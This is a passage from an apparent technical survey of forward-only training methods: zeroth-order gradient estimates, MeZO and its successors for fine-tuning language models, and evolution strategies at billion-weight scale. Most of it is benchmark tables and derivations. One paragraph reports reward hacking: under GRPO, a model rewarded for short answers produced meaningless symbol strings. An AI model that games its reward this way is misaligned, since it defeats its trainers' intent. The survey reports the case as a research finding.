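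In the third application, DeepZero trained a network to correct errors in a fluid simulation. A simulator divides space into a grid, and a coarse grid is fast but inaccurate. The test simulated a fluid flowing past a rod on a coarse grid of 32 × 64 cells, using a 64 × 128 grid as the standard of accuracy. After every time step, the network adjusted the coarse result and passed it back to the simulator for the next step. The network's errors could therefore accumulate, and training had to account for how the simulator responded to its adjustments.

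Exact gradients would have to pass through the simulator, which many simulators do not allow. DeepZero instead estimated gradients by perturbing the correcting network's weights. It perturbed only 5% of the 56,898 weights at each step, so each gradient estimate took about 2,800 queries, and each query ran the simulator and the network together for 16 time steps.

On five test flows, the corrected simulation was more accurate than both the uncorrected one and one corrected by a network that had trained on stored simulations, without interacting with the simulator. A network trained with exact gradients, which were available because the simulator was differentiable, did better still. DeepZero's result suggests that when a simulator is not differentiable, forward passes are a workable alternative for training a network this small.

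The methods differ mainly in where they apply the perturbations:

| Method | Perturbed variables | Number of variables | Queries per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet without autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | Values of the restored image | 3,072 | 192 |
| ZO-AE-DS, CIFAR-10 | Output of the encoder | 192 | 192 |
| ZO-AE-DS, ten ImageNet classes | Output of the encoder | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| DeepZero, image classifier | 10% of the classifier's weights | 27,000 of 270,000 | 27,000 |
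| DeepZero, ten ImageNet classes | Weights in the denoiser's last layer | Part of one layer or all of it | 1,152 |
| DeepZero, fluid simulation | 5% of the correcting network's weights | 2,800 of 56,898 | 2,800 |

### From 270,000 weights to seven billion

The number of forward passes DeepZero needs for each training step grows in proportion to the number of weights. At the same 90% sparsity, a model with seven billion weights would need 700 million passes per step. If each pass took a tenth of a second, one step would take more than two years on one machine, or about 19 hours on 1,000 machines. Feature reuse might halve these times.

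Greater sparsity cannot close the gap with backpropagation. To return to 27,000 passes per step, DeepZero would have to perturb only 0.0004% of the seven billion weights at a time. Even if the set changed at every step, each weight would be perturbed on average only once in about 260,000 steps. The developers say they do not expect their techniques to make training possible at any scale, and they list the number of queries as a limitation.

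### Training from scratch in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not removed this obstacle. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) attributes the slow convergence of many ZO methods to noisy gradient estimates and considers these methods impractical for training networks from scratch. Liu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DeepZero, write in a 2026 position paper that such training is still mostly limited to small architectures. Of the ten recent ZO methods they list, only four address training from scratch, and two of those also cover fine-tuning.

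Perturbing a layer's outputs instead of its weights reduces the number of variables. A fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. If queries show how each output affects the loss, the chain rule gives the gradient for every weight, as it did for the denoiser. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one example, the error of the estimate depends on the number of outputs, not the number of weights.

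This advantage shrinks when only the average loss over a batch is available, or when a method perturbs many layers at once. It can vanish in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 16 channels in and out has 2,304 weights but produces 16,384 outputs on a 32 × 32 image, so perturbing the weights involves fewer dimensions.

Hübotter and colleagues propose perturbing the weights, but in better directions. A weight affects the loss only through the input it multiplies. If one input to a layer is zero for every image in a batch, perturbing the weights attached to it has no effect and wastes part of the query. More generally, the gradient for a layer's weights always lies in directions that the layer's inputs span. Their method records the inputs during a forward pass, collects them as the columns of a matrix $A$ and uses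 perturbations of the form

$$\Psi\propto R\,C^{\kappa/2},\qquad C=AA^{\top}$$

where $R$ is a matrix of random numbers. Setting $\kappa=0$ gives the ordinary random perturbation. With $\kappa=1$, a direction in which the inputs are ten times as large receives a perturbation ten times as large.

In the paper's tests, agreement with the exact gradient improved steadily as $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 1 and levelled off by about 2. Larger values also bias the estimate towards the dominant input directions. The method reduces waste on the input side of each layer but still has to search at random on the output side.

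*Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Ma and Tian, 2026) also perturbs a network's internal values, but one at a time. It divides the network at its middle layer, changes each value there slightly, measures the effect on the output of the second half, and uses the chain rule to calculate how the middle layer affects the loss. It then repeats this on each half until it reaches single layers. For one input to a network with 64 layers of 100 units, this takes about 38,000 single-layer evaluations, compared with about 41 million for perturbing every weight in turn.

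The estimated gradients were almost identical to the exact ones in a 64-layer network with residual connections, which let each layer's input bypass that layer, but they agreed poorly in plain convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues used the same architecture as DeepZero and describe the method's accuracy as competitive with backpropagation. They used automatic differentiation within each layer, so their implementation is not entirely gradient-free.

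Both 2026 methods need access to the values inside the network, so they could train on hardware that cannot run backpropagation, but could not pass a gradient through a closed simulator or a commercial service. *DeepZero* needs only the final loss, but requires one query per active weight. Its appendix notes that other researchers had fine-tuned language models using a single random direction per step, and attributes their success to good pretraining and a carefully written prompt.

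## 2023–2026: fine-tuning large language models with forward passes only

Anyone who fine-tunes a language model has its weights and could compute exact gradients, so the reason to use a zeroth-order (ZO) method is to save memory. Backpropagation stores every layer's activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The gradient needs as much memory as the weights, and Adam also stores two running averages per weight. Running only the forward pass allows each layer's activations to be discarded as soon as the next layer has used them.

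Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, found that fine-tuning a model with Adam took up to 12 times as much memory as running it. In their tests on OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, a graphics card with 80 GB of memory could run the version with 30 billion weights but could fine-tune only the one with 2.7 billion. *FZOO* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the 30-billion version with Adam needs 633 GB.

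Training fewer weights saves memory, but fine-tuning can still take much more than running the model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and prefix tuning trains a few extra vectors that the model processes ahead of the input. Training with either method still requires storing many activations, because the trained parts are spread throughout the network. In tests by Malladi and colleagues, prefix tuning took about six times as much memory as running the model.

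These ratios describe standard implementations. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the activations and recomputes the others when needed, which saves memory but requires more computation, and it still gives exact gradients. Malladi and colleagues did not include it in their measurements.

### MeZO and the seed trick

Their method, MeZO, uses a two-sided RGE with a single random direction per step. An ordinary implementation would have to store that direction, which has one entry per weight and so doubles the memory needed. MeZO stores only a random seed, a number that determines everything a random number generator produces. Resetting the generator to the same seed reproduces the same direction $z$. Each step works as follows:

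1. Draw a batch of training examples and a seed.
2. Generate $z$ from the seed, entry by entry, and add $\varepsilon z$ to the weights. Run the model on the batch and record the loss, $\ell_+$.
3. Generate $z$ again and subtract $2\varepsilon z$. Run the model on the same batch and record the loss, $\ell_-$.
4. Generate $z$ again and add $\varepsilon z$, which restores the original weights.
5. Calculate the slope $s=(\ell_+-\ell_-)/2\varepsilon$, generate $z$ a fourth time and subtract $\eta s z$ from the weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

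Suppose one weight is 0.5, its entry in $z$ is 1.2 and $\varepsilon=0.001$. The weight becomes 0.5012, then 0.4988, then 0.5 again. If the two losses are 2.301 and 2.299, the slope is 1, and the weight falls by 1.2 times the learning rate. Every other weight uses the same slope with its own entry of $z$.

MeZO changes the weights in place, so it never stores a second copy of the model. To save time, it generates the noise for a whole weight matrix at once, which adds at most 0.86 GB of memory for the 66-billion-weight OPT model.

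The seed also makes the fine-tuned model easy to store, because it can be rebuilt from the starting model, one seed and the slope from each step, without the training data or any further forward passes. The seed and slopes for 20,000 steps take up less than 0.1 MB, while a LoRA update for the 66-billion-parameter model takes up 38 MB. Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 position paper that several machines can cooperate in the same way, by exchanging seeds and slopes instead of whole gradients.

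### Accuracy and number of steps

Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO on RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, and on OPT models with 13, 30 and 66 billion weights. The table gives results for the 13-billion-weight model after training on 1,000 examples per task. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Before training | MeZO | Adam |
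|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 59.6 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 59.0 | 67.6 | 77.1 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 80.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

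"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" reports that MeZO came within one percentage point of Adam, or did better, on seven of eleven tasks. This count takes the best result on each task from three versions, which adjusted all the weights, a LoRA update or a prefix. The version that adjusted all the weights met the same standard on six tasks. On two of those, COPA and ReCoRD, training with Adam had made the model worse, so leaving the model unchanged would also have met the standard.

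MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for Adam. But on the 30-billion-parameter model, each MeZO step took about an eighth of the time on an eighth as many GPUs, so MeZO used about half as many GPU-hours in total. Malladi and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the implementation. Later measurements on a smaller model showed the opposite result.

MeZO can also optimize a score that has no useful gradient. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 78.5 when fine-tuned directly on SQuAD's overlap score instead of the usual loss. This was lower than with the usual loss but far above the 46.2 it scored before fine-tuning.

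### Why billions of weights did not take trillions of steps

According to the bounds described earlier, a ZO method needs on the order of $d$ times as many steps as gradient descent. For a model with 13 billion weights, matching Adam's 625 steps would take about 8 trillion steps, whereas MeZO took 20,000. The comparison is loose because Adam is not plain gradient descent and the two methods did not always reach the same accuracy, but neither difference could explain a factor of 400 million.

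Malladi and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of weights directly. MeZO did not converge much faster when it adjusted only a LoRA update or a prefix, which involves thousands of times fewer variables than full fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues attribute this to low effective rank. A ZO method can take longer steps if the loss is flat in most directions. The effective rank $r$, the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one, is low when this is the case. Suppose the curvatures are 10, 5 and 1 in three directions and 0.00001 in each of a million others. They add up to 26, so the effective rank is 2.6, although the function has more than a million variables. Malladi and colleagues prove that with $n$ random directions per step, the slowdown relative to gradient descent is of order $r/n$ and does not depend on the number of parameters $d$. If Adam's 625 steps fairly represent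 gradient descent, MeZO's 32-fold slowdown would suggest an effective rank in the tens.

The proof assumes that the effective rank stays low throughout a neighbourhood of the current weights. A further result, on how quickly the loss approaches its minimum, also assumes that the gradient is small only when the loss is near that minimum.

Malladi and colleagues could not measure the effective rank of a large language model because that would take too much computation, so their evidence is indirect. In smaller trained networks, nearly all the curvatures are close to zero, and other researchers have fine-tuned language models by adjusting fewer than 200 variables. They also assume that the model has, in effect, already trained for many steps on something close to the new task, so their argument doesn't cover training from random weights.

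### An explanation based on the model's outputs

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, proposed an explanation that does not mention curvature. They looked at how a training step on one example changes the model's outputs on another. Let $a$ be the gradient of the training example's loss and $b$ the gradient of one output on the other example. A small step along the exact gradient changes that output in proportion to $a\cdot b$. A ZO step with $P$ random directions replaces this number with

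$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}(u_i\cdot a)(u_i\cdot b)$$

The average value of this expression is $a\cdot b$. If $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and the directions are Gaussian, its typical error is at most $\sqrt{2/P}$, or 0.2 for 50 directions, however many weights the model has. The weights move almost entirely perpendicular to the true gradient, but the outputs still change by roughly the right amount.

Li and colleagues extend this to all $V$ outputs of a model. Their bound on the difference between a ZO step and an exact one grows as $\sqrt{V\ln V/P}$, times a factor that depends on the model and the learning rate. To test it, they fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on SST-2. With 50 directions per step, training closely followed training with exact gradients at all three sizes. In a separate test on a small artificial network, also with 50 directions, raising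 the number of outputs from 2 to 1,000 increased the relative error from 0.28 to 3.7.

MeZO uses one direction per step, so the error in a single step can be larger than the intended change, but these errors partly cancel over many small steps. If the model barely changes over 50 steps, those steps have about the same effect as one step with 50 directions. MeZO's 20,000 steps would then amount to about 400 accurate ones, not far from Adam's 625.

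The bound is less helpful for text generation than for sentiment classification with two possible answers, which is a much easier case. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, for which the bound allows very large errors, yet MeZO nearly matched Adam on SQuAD.

Li and colleagues conclude that ZO fine-tuning can avoid the dependence on $d$ even without low effective rank. Their derivation does not fully support this because it leaves out the term that causes the classical slowdown, which grows with the squared length of the step. With 50 directions and 1.3 billion weights, that squared length is about 26 million times larger for the ZO step than for the exact gradient step. The omitted term evidently did little damage in their experiments, as one would expect if the loss is flat in most directions. Their explanation and the one based on low effective rank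 therefore seem to depend on each other.

The kernel analysis also assumes that the kernel, the matrix of products such as $a\cdot b$, changes slowly during training. This is reasonable when fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Li and colleagues say that this assumption fails when a model is trained from scratch, and that the analysis doesn't cover long chains of reasoning, where each output affects the next.

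### Dependence on the wording of the task

The strongest objection to these results is that prompts made the tasks unusually easy. The prompts in MeZO's training examples turn each task into the kind of text prediction the model learned in pretraining. For SST-2, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank after the film review, and the model chooses between "great" and "terrible". With this prompt, RoBERTa-large classified 79% of reviews correctly before any fine-tuning.

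Malladi and colleagues tested what happened without the prompt, using 16 training examples per class and 10,000 forward passes:

| Task | Number of classes | With prompt | Without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 89.6% | 51.9% |
| SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 3 | 65.1% | 34.8% |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 66.7% | 19.5% |

Without prompts, the results were barely better than guessing. The researchers describe 10,000 passes as a small budget, so longer training might have helped, but they used prompts in all their other experiments.

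Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, using the SST-2, RTE and WiC datasets. They tested MeZO and three later methods with and without prompts that make the task resemble pretraining. Without these prompts, most of the methods lost a lot of accuracy and their ranking changed. The method that does best with prompts may therefore not be the best optimizer. Fine-tuning with exact gradients does not need such prompts, so Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should report results both with and without them.

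This dependence on prompts fits the theory, since Malladi and colleagues assume that a prompt brings the new task close to the pretraining task and so keeps the effective rank low. Users therefore have much less reason to expect MeZO to work on a task that no prompt can bring close to pretraining.

A better estimator can reduce the dependence on task-specific prompts. *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2024) combined MeZO with SVRG, the correction for batch noise mentioned earlier. The method worked without such prompts on models with up to 7 billion weights, and its accuracy was up to 20% higher than MeZO's. It often passed MeZO's best accuracy in half the GPU-hours. The models were pretrained, so this result does not extend to training from scratch.

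### Searching fewer directions

Most attempts to improve on MeZO change the random directions. One approach, also used in DeepZero, multiplies the random direction by a mask of zeros and ones so that each step perturbs only some of the weights. The error of the gradient estimate then grows with the number of weights perturbed instead of the total number. Sparse-MeZO applies this approach to language models.

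However, a smaller search space helps only if it contains a disproportionately large share of the gradient's squared length. If a method perturbs a random 1% of the weights, its estimate's squared cosine with that part of the gradient is typically 100 times higher than that of MeZO's estimate with the full gradient, but that part has only about 1% of the full gradient's squared length. The two effects cancel, so the estimate is no better aligned with the full gradient than MeZO's. Improving on MeZO requires choosing the weights well, which takes extra computation.

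A subspace method restricts the perturbation to a limited set of combinations of weights. Lang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization*, give the estimator for a weight matrix $X$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns:

$$\hat G=\frac{f(X+\mu P\Psi)-f(X)}{\mu}\,P\Psi$$

Here $P$ has $m$ rows and only $r$ orthonormal columns, and $\Psi$ is an $r\times n$ matrix with Gaussian entries. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix and $r=64$, the search covers 327,680 variables instead of 26 million. For small $\mu$, the estimate averages to $PP^{\top}G$, the part of the true gradient $G$ that lies in the subspace, and the method discards the rest, $(I-PP^{\top})G$.

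For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the estimate averages to (3, 0), which loses the second component. With a subspace along (0.6, 0.8), the gradient's own direction, the estimate would average to the full (3, 4).

Lang and colleagues argue that the loss is small in practice because the gradients of large models have low rank, so a few directions contain nearly all of their length. The loss would be small if $P$ were chosen to match the gradient, but they choose it at random and redraw it every 100 steps. A random 64-dimensional subspace keeps on average 64/5,120, or 1.25%, of the gradient's squared length, whatever the gradient's rank. The same cancellation applies as with randomly chosen weights.

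Adding only this estimator to MeZO gave mixed results. With OPT-13B, it improved accuracy on all six language tasks. With LLaMA3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, it improved accuracy on two tasks, made no difference on one and reduced it on three.

The full method, ZO-Muon, made a clearer difference. It averages several estimates within the subspace, usually four for language models, and then applies gradient orthogonalization. Orthogonalization treats the averaged estimate as a sum of patterns and gives them all equal strength, so that no single pattern dominates the step. Orthogonalizing MeZO's full-space estimate did not help, probably because this also strengthened patterns that were mostly noise.

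*AGZO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the subspace using the model's activations. As Hübotter and colleagues also observed, the gradient of a linear layer's weights always lies in the span of the layer's inputs. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on SST-2, the ten leading input directions contained almost the entire gradient in most layers. AGZO finds each layer's leading input directions during the first forward pass, then immediately discards that layer's activations. It perturbs the weights only along those directions.

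For a layer with 5,120 inputs and outputs, a random direction over all the weights has a typical cosine of 0.0002 with the gradient. Perturbing only along a single input direction would raise the cosine to 0.014 if that direction contained the entire gradient. Lin and colleagues used one direction per layer in their experiments, so they probably lost some of the gradient. They report consistently better alignment and accuracy than MeZO on Qwen3 and Pangu models, with almost the same peak memory.

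### Keeping the update compact

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* that low-rank perturbations can add up to a high-rank change. Methods such as LOZO and SubZero keep drawing new subspaces and adding each step to the full weights, so the total change eventually no longer fits in a small LoRA-style file.

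Perturbing the two factors of a LoRA update avoids this, but makes the search depend on how the update is factored. For example, the products 1 × 1 and 10 × 0.1 are equal, but adding 0.01 to both factors changes the first by about 0.02 and the second by about 0.10. Wang and colleagues instead perturb the product in directions that do not depend on how it is factored, then reduce the result to the chosen rank after each step.

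The method averaged 65.5% over eleven tasks on a 1.3-billion-weight OPT model, compared with 65.1% for the strongest existing zeroth-order method. Every method in this comparison ran for 20,000 steps, with two forward passes per step. The difference is small, so the main benefit is the compact update.

### Curvature scaling and learned directions

If the loss curves 100 times more along one weight than along another, a step size shared by both must be small enough for the first. Curvature scaling makes the perturbation smaller where the curvature is high and larger where it is low. HiZOO does this by estimating the curvature for every weight, which takes extra forward passes and a lot of memory. However, when Wang and colleagues ran the published code with their settings, the scaling had no effect, and HiZOO made the same updates as MeZO with twice as many forward passes.

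Parfenov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling*, try to learn which directions are useful to sample. Their method draws each direction from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and gradually moves $\mu$ towards directions that agree with the gradient. If $\mu$ lines up with the gradient, the cosine between the sampled direction and the gradient no longer shrinks as the dimension $d$ grows. The bandit attack on image classifiers also kept a running estimate of the gradient.

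Parfenov and colleagues prove that the alignment improves at every step under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the method follows the exact slope of the expected alignment, which a practical version has to estimate from noisy losses. It also limits the step size in proportion to the squared cosine between $\mu$ and the gradient. That squared cosine is about $1/d$ for a random starting guess, so the early steps have to be as small as those of an ordinary ZO method. Because $\mu$ has one number per weight, storing it takes as much memory as the model itself, or 14 GB for seven billion weights at two bytes each. The researchers nevertheless report substantially better results than standard ZO methods.

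### Comparison at equal numbers of queries

Lang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on SST-2 with eight zeroth-order methods, allowing each 40,000 forward passes. "Subspace-MeZO" is MeZO with their random-subspace estimator, and FZOO adapts its step size to the spread of the losses along several random directions.

| Method | Accuracy | Time | Graphics cards | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
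| Adam, all weights | 96.0% | 22 min | 4 | 131 GB |
| LoRA, exact gradients | 95.0% | 14 min | 2 | 56 GB |
| MeZO | 92.7% | 4 h 52 min | 1 | 21.0 GB |
| Sparse-MeZO | 92.1% | 9 h 8 min | 1 | 21.3 GB |
| HiZOO | 93.5% | 7 h 10 min | 1 | 39.3 GB |
| LOZO | 92.5% | 5 h 4 min | 1 | 20.0 GB |
| SubZero | 92.1% | 5 h 34 min | 1 | 20.2 GB |
| Subspace-MeZO | 92.3% | 4 h 20 min | 1 | 19.2 GB |
| FZOO | 94.3% | 5 h 20 min | 1 | 20.1 GB |
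| ZO-Muon | 94.3% | 3 h 57 min | 1 | 19.4 GB |

With 1,000 test examples, the number Malladi and colleagues used, chance would typically shift a score by about 0.8 percentage points. By that standard, the sparse method and the three simpler subspace methods are indistinguishable from MeZO. Sparse-MeZO also took almost twice as long as MeZO for the same number of queries.

The differences between the methods are clearer on harder tasks. On RTE, ZO-Muon reached 81.2% and MeZO 74.4%, compared with 92.0% for Adam. On WiC, where guessing gives about 50%, ZO-Muon reached 65.2%, MeZO 57.8% and Adam 72.6%.

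None of the zeroth-order (ZO) methods saved time on this model. LoRA with exact gradients used about half a GPU-hour, while ZO-Muon used four and MeZO almost five. But ZO-Muon needed only about a third of LoRA's total memory. Forward-only training therefore makes sense for a model of this size mainly when someone has only one graphics card and is willing to wait.

Lang and colleagues also fine-tuned image models, which take no text prompt. On CIFAR-100, a large vision transformer reached 91.7% accuracy with exact gradients, 72.4% with ZO-Muon and 47.3% with MeZO. FZOO, which had tied for the best ZO result on SST-2, scored 1.1%, about the same as guessing among the 100 classes. These gaps are much wider than those on the language tasks, which suggests that success on prompted language tasks is a poor guide to how these methods perform elsewhere.

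The comparison leaves out the forward gradient, which uses the exact slope along a random direction instead of a finite difference. On RoBERTa-large, Malladi and colleagues found that it needed 831 MB of memory beyond the weights, compared with 328 MB for MeZO and 24,156 MB for backpropagation. It also has to store the random direction, which brings its total memory use to slightly more than twice that of running the model.

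Liu and colleagues reviewed ten recent ZO methods, none of which was published with a comparison to the forward gradient. They know of only one such comparison, in ZO-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues. The forward gradient also follows a single random direction but measures the slope without finite differences, so its results would show how much of the remaining gap to Adam comes from the choice of directions and how much from finite differences.

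## 2025–2026: evolution strategies on models with billions of parameters

While MeZO tests one random direction per update, evolution strategies (ES) test a population of model copies, each with different random noise added to its weights. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues showed that ES could match reinforcement learning on games and simulated control tasks, but for years afterwards researchers used them only on networks with at most a few million weights. Most assumed that ES would fail on much larger networks. A 2019 analysis by Anirudh Vemula and colleagues supported this view, finding that the number of samples needed to explore by changing weights grows with the square of the number of weights. Researchers who applied ES to language models mostly adjusted small parts of them, such as a final layer with 325 weights.

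In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every weight in models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used only 30 copies of the model per update. They report that earlier work on far smaller networks used 10,000 or more.

### Fine-tuning with 30 copies

For each copy, the program generates Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_i$ and adds $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the weights, with $\sigma=0.001$. The copy answers a batch of training questions, always choosing the most likely next token, and receives an average score $R_i$. The program then removes the noise using MeZO's seed trick and moves on to the next copy. When all $N$ copies have scores, the program updates the weights:

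$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad Z_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose four copies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their standardized scores $Z_i$ are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the weights move towards the last copy's noise and away from the first's. If one weight's noise was 0.5 in the first copy and 1.2 in the last, the sum for that weight is $1.41\times(1.2-0.5)\approx0.99$. Dividing by the four copies and multiplying by the learning rate $\alpha=0.0005$ gives an increase of about 0.0001.

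Apart from the standardization, this is an RGE with 30 directions. For a model with seven billion weights, the earlier cosine formula gives a typical cosine of 0.00007 between the estimate and the gradient. The method therefore probably relies on a low effective rank, as MeZO does.

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They trained on 200 puzzles for 500 updates, which required 15,000 perturbed copies of the model. If every copy attempted all 200 puzzles, the copies wrote three million answers in total.

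They compared ES with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the group average. It then uses backpropagation to make the tokens in the better answers more likely. All the methods used the same number of training answers. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test puzzles solved.

| Model | Before training | Better of PPO and GRPO | ES |
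|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES did best on every model, with the same settings throughout. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model, but tried only four combinations.

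### Learning from one score per answer

A Countdown answer may be hundreds of tokens long, but it is scored only at the end. A reinforcement learning algorithm has to use this score to adjust every token, with no indication of which tokens helped, and GRPO gives them all the same credit. It also samples each token at random, which adds randomness to the score at every step. In ES, the only randomness is the noise added to the weights of each copy of the model. The copy's answers then depend entirely on its weights, so the score applies directly to that noise.

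The score also doesn't need to be differentiable. A single answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many questions and many copies gives ES a smoother function to optimize.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this averaging also discourages reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. ES favours weights whose neighbours also score well, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights gains little. When the team rewarded a seven-billion-weight model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. ES did not produce such strings. The team used two training questions and eight test questions, too few to support a general claim.

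### Replications and comparisons at matched compute

A later study mostly failed to reproduce the advantage over reinforcement learning. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES code on two small models and four mathematical tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points.

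In their Countdown test of the one-billion-weight Llama model, ES solved 15.2% of the puzzles, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had reported, but GRPO solved 37.6% instead of 14.5%. The original ES result was therefore roughly reproducible for this model, but the GRPO baseline was probably too weak, which helps to explain the disagreement. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could be responsible.

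Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared ES and GRPO using equal amounts of computation. They gave ES 32 copies and GRPO eight answers per question, which implies that backpropagation makes a GRPO answer take about four times as much computation as an ES answer. They measured how often a model's first answer was correct and how often at least one of 32 answers was. The table gives averages over several benchmarks, in per cent. The first three models were trained on school mathematics problems and the last on harder ones.

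| Model | First answer: before | GRPO | ES | Any of 32: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO gave better first answers than ES on all four models, and ES slightly lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's average first-answer score. With 32 attempts, ES did better on all four. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few ways of answering, which helps the first attempt but makes the other attempts too similar.

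Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern on models with up to 32 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, ES typically matched reinforcement learning when models had two attempts at each problem, and did better when they had more. Several of these researchers also worked on the original ES paper, but their result agrees with that of Ba and colleagues. The benefit matters most when a user can check many answers and keep a correct one, as with mathematical proofs or computer programs.

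### Forgetting and random drift

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already has. Abdi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a short passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

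Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain this movement as a random walk. Consider one weight during one update. The noise in each copy has variance 1, and the squares of the $N$ standardized scores add up to $N$, so random noise gives the sum $\sum Z_i\varepsilon_i$ a variance of $N$. Multiplying the sum by $\alpha/N$ gives a variance of $\alpha^2/N$. For $d$ weights and $T$ updates with fresh noise, the typical distance moved is

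$$\|\Delta\theta\|\approx\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

Hoy and colleagues fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn, using 30 copies, 100 updates per task and $\alpha=0.00075$. For these settings, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, so almost all the movement was noise. GRPO reached similar accuracy on the first task after moving the weights a distance of 1.00.

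Most of this drift is harmless because it follows directions in which the loss is nearly flat, but some of it affects other abilities. After the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Training with ES for 300 updates per task instead of 100 gave higher accuracy when each task was trained separately, but made the model forget earlier tasks when the tasks were trained in sequence.

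The formula also implies that halving the drift distance requires four times as many copies, and therefore four times as many forward passes, if the other settings stay the same.

Ba and colleagues dispute that large drift necessarily causes forgetting. In their experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but undoing most of the changes, smallest first, had little effect on the trained task. First-answer accuracy on five tasks outside the training set changed by an average of only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points for the first three models in the table. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on 200 training examples. This is plausible, since Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task. However, the three studies also used different models and tests, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

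### EGGROLL: noise from thin matrices

Ordinary ES is slow because each copy of the model has its own noise for every weight, and so needs its own full set of weights. A graphics card can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory, so it works efficiently when many inputs share the same weights. Qiu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using few copies and having each one answer many questions.

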